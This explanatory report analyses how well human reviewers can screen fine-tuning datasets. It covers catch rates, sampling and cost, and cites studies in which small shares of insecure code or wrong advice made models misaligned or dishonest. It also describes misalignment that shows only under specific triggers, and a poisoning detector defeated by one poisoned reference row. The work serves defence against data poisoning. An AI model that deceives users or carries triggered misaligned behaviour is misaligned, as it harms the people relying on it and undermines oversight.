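Many of the published datasets have 6,000 rows. If half of those rows are bad, the thorough reviewer misses 750 of the 3,000 bad rows and keeps 2,400 of the good ones, so 24% of the remaining data is bad. The lenient reviewer leaves 2,100 bad rows and 2,850 good ones, so 42% is bad. The table shows the results for other starting points.

| Bad share at the start | Bad share left by thorough reviewer | Rows left | Bad share left by lenient reviewer | Rows left |
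|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 4,635 | 3.7% | 5,625 |
| 25% | 9.4% | 3,975 | 19.7% | 5,325 |
| 50% | 23.8% | 3,150 | 42.4% | 4,950 |
| 75% | 48.4% | 2,325 | 68.9% | 4,575 |
| 100% | 100% | 1,500 | 100% | 4,200 |

Removing the flagged rows multiplies the number of bad rows per good row by (1 − r)/(1 − f), which is about 0.31 for the thorough reviewer and 0.74 for the lenient one. If a reviewer flags good and bad rows at the same rate, the factor is 1, and the developer loses data without reducing the proportion of bad rows.

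The same relationship gives the catch rate needed to reach a target. To bring a half-bad dataset down to 5% bad, a reviewer who wrongly flags 20% of good rows would have to catch about 96% of the bad ones. To bring a dataset from 5% bad to 1%, the same reviewer would have to catch about 85%. Both rates are higher than any in the table of borrowed catch rates.

If every row is bad, a review that catches only some of them leaves a dataset that is still entirely bad. Removal could still help if the remaining rows were too few to affect the model. Paulo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, a small openly available model, on parts of a dataset of bad career advice. A random 5% of the rows, or about 300, misaligned the model slightly more than the full dataset did. Training once on each row of a 1% subset, or about 60 rows, had little effect. When the researchers repeated the rows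 to keep the amount of training constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did.

A reviewer would therefore have to catch well over 95% of such a dataset to make it harmless by removal alone, at least for that model. The thorough reviewer leaves 1,500 rows, five times the number that was enough to misalign the model.

Reviewers remove the more obvious errors first, so the rows that survive a review are not a random sample. But the surviving rows may be harmful. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on only the 20% of rows with the lowest estimated influence, it still became misaligned.

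### How much bad data it takes to misalign a model

The benefit of removing bad examples from a mixed dataset depends on how much bad data a model can tolerate. That amount has varied widely across experiments with different mixtures.

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 rows and varied the share of bad rows. GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. When they mixed insecure code with secure code, even mild misalignment appeared only once 75% of the code was insecure.

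Ouyang and colleagues used the same model and dataset size and tested five mixtures, with 10% to 90% of the data correct. Their graphs show noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% of the finance, health or legal data is wrong, and none from mixtures of good and bad code.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead added bad medical answers to a standard set of ordinary instructions. They measured honesty by whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, such as when a company wants it to tell customers that an unsafe product is healthy. Adding 1% bad data lowered honesty scores by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the original models.

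| Bad data and good data | Model | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong and correct health advice | GPT-4o | Misaligned at 25% bad | Wang and colleagues |
| Insecure and secure code | GPT-4o | Mildly misaligned at 75% bad | Wang and colleagues |
| Wrong and correct finance, health or legal answers | GPT-4o | Noticeably misaligned only above 75% bad | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Bad medical answers and ordinary instructions | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Less honest at 1% bad | Hu and colleagues |
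| Insecure code and harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% misaligned answers in standard tests at up to 90% bad, but misaligned at 5% bad when asked to answer as a Python string | *Conditional misalignment* |

These figures do not establish a single safe limit. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that 25% is not a lower bound, because earlier studies had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of poisoned data. They also found that a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o, which they associate with toxic characters, was already substantially stronger at 5% bad data, while the model's answers still scored 0% for misalignment.

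The two studies of health advice may have reached different results partly because they tested models differently. Ouyang and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so they could easily have missed misbehaviour that appears in only a few percent of answers. They also describe the effects of small amounts of bad data inconsistently, calling the effects of 10% to 25% insignificant in the results section but saying in the discussion that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose tenfold.

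The evidence for harm at 1% has its own weaknesses. Hu and colleagues measured dishonesty rather than the malicious answers measured in other studies, and on a second test of deception, the rate didn't rise steadily with the share of bad data. Llama-3.1-8B was deceptive in 25.7% of cases after training on ordinary instructions alone, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Differences of a few points on that test could easily be noise.

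The results in *Conditional misalignment* are more troubling for row removal. The paper tested models on the standard questions, with and without an instruction to put the answer in a Python string. With the instruction, models trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. On the standard tests alone, both models would have looked nearly clean. On some questions, a moderate share of insecure code produced more misalignment than a large one, so removing some of the bad rows could make the model worse on those questions.

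In another of these experiments, the researchers mixed 20% poisonous fish recipes with 80% ordinary recipes that contained no fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The ordinary recipes had limited the misaligned answers to one subject but hadn't eliminated them. The same could happen if a reviewer removes most of the harmful examples from a mixed dataset but misses those on one subject.

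These findings suggest that the thorough reviewer would leave the half-bad dataset with 24% wrong health advice, about enough to misalign GPT-4o, and that the lenient reviewer would leave it with 42%, clearly more than enough. In a mixture of secure and insecure code, either reviewer might reduce the insecure share below the level at which standard tests detect misbehaviour, but neither would reduce it below the 5% at which *Conditional misalignment* still found some.

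The errors that remain after a review are probably subtler than average, which may reduce the harm a little. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data alone. The model was deceptive in 22.2% of cases after training on correct answers, 29.4% after subtly wrong ones and 34.5% after severely wrong ones. Ouyang and colleagues report that correct data removes the effect of subtle errors faster than the effect of obvious ones. But in their experiment, subtle errors tended to cause more misalignment than obvious ones when almost all the data was wrong.

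Direct evidence on removing rows comes from AI reviewers and is mixed. *Alignment Forecasting* compared its filter with deleting a random half of the UltraChat conversations. Random deletion gave the worst results of four methods on three of the four models, so a smaller dataset is not automatically safer. The filter had mixed results against random deletion of the same number of rows.

### Rejecting a dataset from a sample

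A developer who is deciding whether to refuse a dataset doesn't need to find every bad row. Suppose that a reviewer reads n rows chosen at random. Each row has a probability p of being bad and, if it is bad, a probability r of being flagged. The chance of at least one true flag is:

1 − (1 − pr)^n

If every row in a dataset is bad and a reviewer catches only 30% of the bad rows they read, they have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one in a sample of 20. If 5% of the rows are bad, the same reviewer has a 78% chance with a sample of 100. For a 95% chance, the sample must have about 3/(pr) rows, where p is the fraction of rows that are bad and r is the fraction of those the reviewer catches. For this reviewer, that is about 200 rows if 5% of the data is bad and 1,000 if 1% is.

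A true flag is useful only if the developer can tell it from a false alarm. The table compares how many flags to expect from a suspect dataset and from an entirely good one.

| Sample | Reviewer | Expected flags if all rows are good | Expected flags in the suspect dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rows, all bad | Thorough | 4 | 15 |
| 20 rows, all bad | Lenient | 1 | 6 |
| 100 rows, 5% bad | Thorough | 20 | 22.75 |
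| 100 rows, 5% bad | Lenient | 5 | 6.25 |

Six flags in 20 rows would be strong evidence against the dataset. With the lenient reviewer, a faultless dataset would produce that many only about three times in 10,000. Six flags in 100 rows would be very weak evidence, because a faultless dataset would produce at least six 38% of the time.

The expected excess is p(r − f) for each row in the sample, so it shrinks as faults become rarer. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of rejecting a dataset that is 5% bad and will accept a 5% chance of rejecting a faultless one. If the decision rests only on the number of flags, the lenient reviewer would have to read about 2,000 rows and the thorough reviewer about 1,350. If half the rows in the dataset were bad, a few dozen would be enough.

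The calculation also needs a reliable false-alarm rate for this reviewer on this kind of text. The developer can measure it by mixing rows known to be correct into the sample. A rate from a different subject could be badly misleading. If the lenient reviewer wrongly flags 10% of legal answers instead of 5%, a hundred good legal answers will produce ten flags and look worse than the dataset that was 5% bad.

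Rechecking each flag avoids most of this problem. In the sample of 100 rows with a 5% bad rate, the lenient reviewer raises about six flags, few enough for an expert to examine closely. If the expert confirms 75% of the true flags and rejects all the false ones, the chance of catching at least one bad row falls only from 78% to 68%.

The developer must then decide how many confirmed errors are too many, since ordinary datasets contain honest mistakes. If 1% of the rows are wrong, the lenient reviewer has a 26% chance of flagging at least one of them in a sample of 100. Rejecting any dataset with one confirmed error would therefore exclude many ordinary ones. Several errors of the same kind are more suspicious than the same number of unrelated errors.

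### Faults that a reviewer cannot recognise

The sampling formula assumes that every bad row gives the reviewer a new chance to notice the fault. That is reasonable when the reviewer can recognize the fault but sometimes overlooks it, but wrong when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognize it.

Reviewers probably miss MD5 mostly because they don't know it is unsafe. If a dataset consists entirely of functions that use MD5 to protect passwords, and only three in ten programmers know the danger, the average catch rate is 30%. A randomly chosen programmer also has only a 30% chance of flagging anything, whether the sample has 20 rows or 2,000. It would take nine independently chosen programmers to have a 95% chance of including at least one who knows.

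Most of the studies behind the borrowed rates can't show how much a low catch rate is due to reviewers lacking the knowledge to recognize a problem and how much is due to their overlooking it.

The formula also fails for datasets whose rows contain no fault, such as the statements of unusual taste. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that 5.88% of models' coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after fine-tuning on preferences about bodily waste. These rates are similar to the 4.01% that the paper cites from another study for insecure code. The true catch rate for such fault-free rows is zero, so a review has no chance of a true flag at any sample size.

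The experiment by Zeng and colleagues also shows why approved rows may not be safe to use as a trusted reference. Some automatic tools find poisoned data by comparing it with a small set of examples that the developer believes to be clean. One detector found 99.95% of the poisoned images when all 100 reference images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. If a developer builds the reference set from rows that reviewers approved, a single poisoned row that the reviewers missed could cause the tool to miss most of the poisoned data.

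### The cost of a review

The developer's goal, whether cleaning a dataset or deciding whether to reject it, affects the time needed far more than the reviewers' reading speed does. The table uses three speeds from the studies of annotators. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten. OpenAI's contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code.

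| Time per row | 20 rows | 100 rows | 2,000 rows | 6,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1 hour | 5 hours | 100 hours | 300 hours |
| 10 minutes | 3 hours | 17 hours | 333 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 50 minutes | 17 hours | 83 hours | 1,667 hours | 5,000 hours |

A full review at three minutes per row would take one person seven and a half 40-hour weeks. At 50 minutes per row, it would take about 2.4 years. The 50-minute figure is probably too high for short training examples, because OpenAI's contractors were writing detailed criticism and not just approving or rejecting.

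At the rates Wen and colleagues paid, 6,000 correct verdicts would cost $18,000 for reading questions and up to $54,000 for programs. Doctors and security specialists would probably cost more, and a second reviewer would double the cost.

Rechecking the flagged rows adds to the total review time. In the half-bad dataset, the thorough reviewer flags 2,250 bad rows and 600 good ones. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of these 2,850 rows would need 475 hours, more than the first review takes at three minutes per row. Deleting the flagged rows without a recheck saves that time but also removes the 600 good rows.

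Sampling takes much less time when most of a dataset is bad. A reviewer who can recognise the fault needs only one hour to read 20 rows of a wholly bad dataset, at three minutes each. If only 5% of the rows are bad and the developer relies on counting flags, the lenient reviewer would need to read 2,000 rows, which would take 100 hours, a third of the time for a full review.

### Which assumption matters most

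When flagged rows are removed, the catch rate affects the share of bad rows left much more than the false-alarm rate does. If half the rows in a medical-advice dataset are bad, and reviewers flag 60% of the bad rows (the central catch rate) and 20% of the good ones, 33% of the remaining rows are bad. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 28% increases that share only from 30% to 36%. Raising the catch rate from the low figure of 33% to the high figure of 80% reduces it from 46% to 20%.

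The starting share of bad rows matters even more. If it is 25% instead of 50%, the reviewer leaves 14% bad data, and if it is 75%, the reviewer leaves 60%. The developer can estimate this share from a sample. If the reviewer flags a share q of the sampled rows, then:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

With q at 40%, r at 60% and f at 20%, the estimate is that 50% of the rows are bad. But if the real catch rate for this fault is 45%, the same flags mean that 80% are bad. An error in the catch rate therefore affects the estimates of both how bad the data was and how much the review removed.

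The estimate depends most on the assumption that a reviewer has an independent chance of catching each bad row. If a reviewer checks 20 rows of a wholly bad dataset, raising the catch rate from 30% to 80% only raises the chance of correctly flagging at least one row from 99.9% to almost 100%. But if the average catch rate is 30% because only three reviewers in ten can recognise the fault, that chance falls to 30%. Testing a reviewer on ten planted examples of the suspected fault would usually show whether they can recognise it. If the developer doesn't know what fault to plant, the 99.9% figure is unreliable, even for a reviewer who has done well on other errors.
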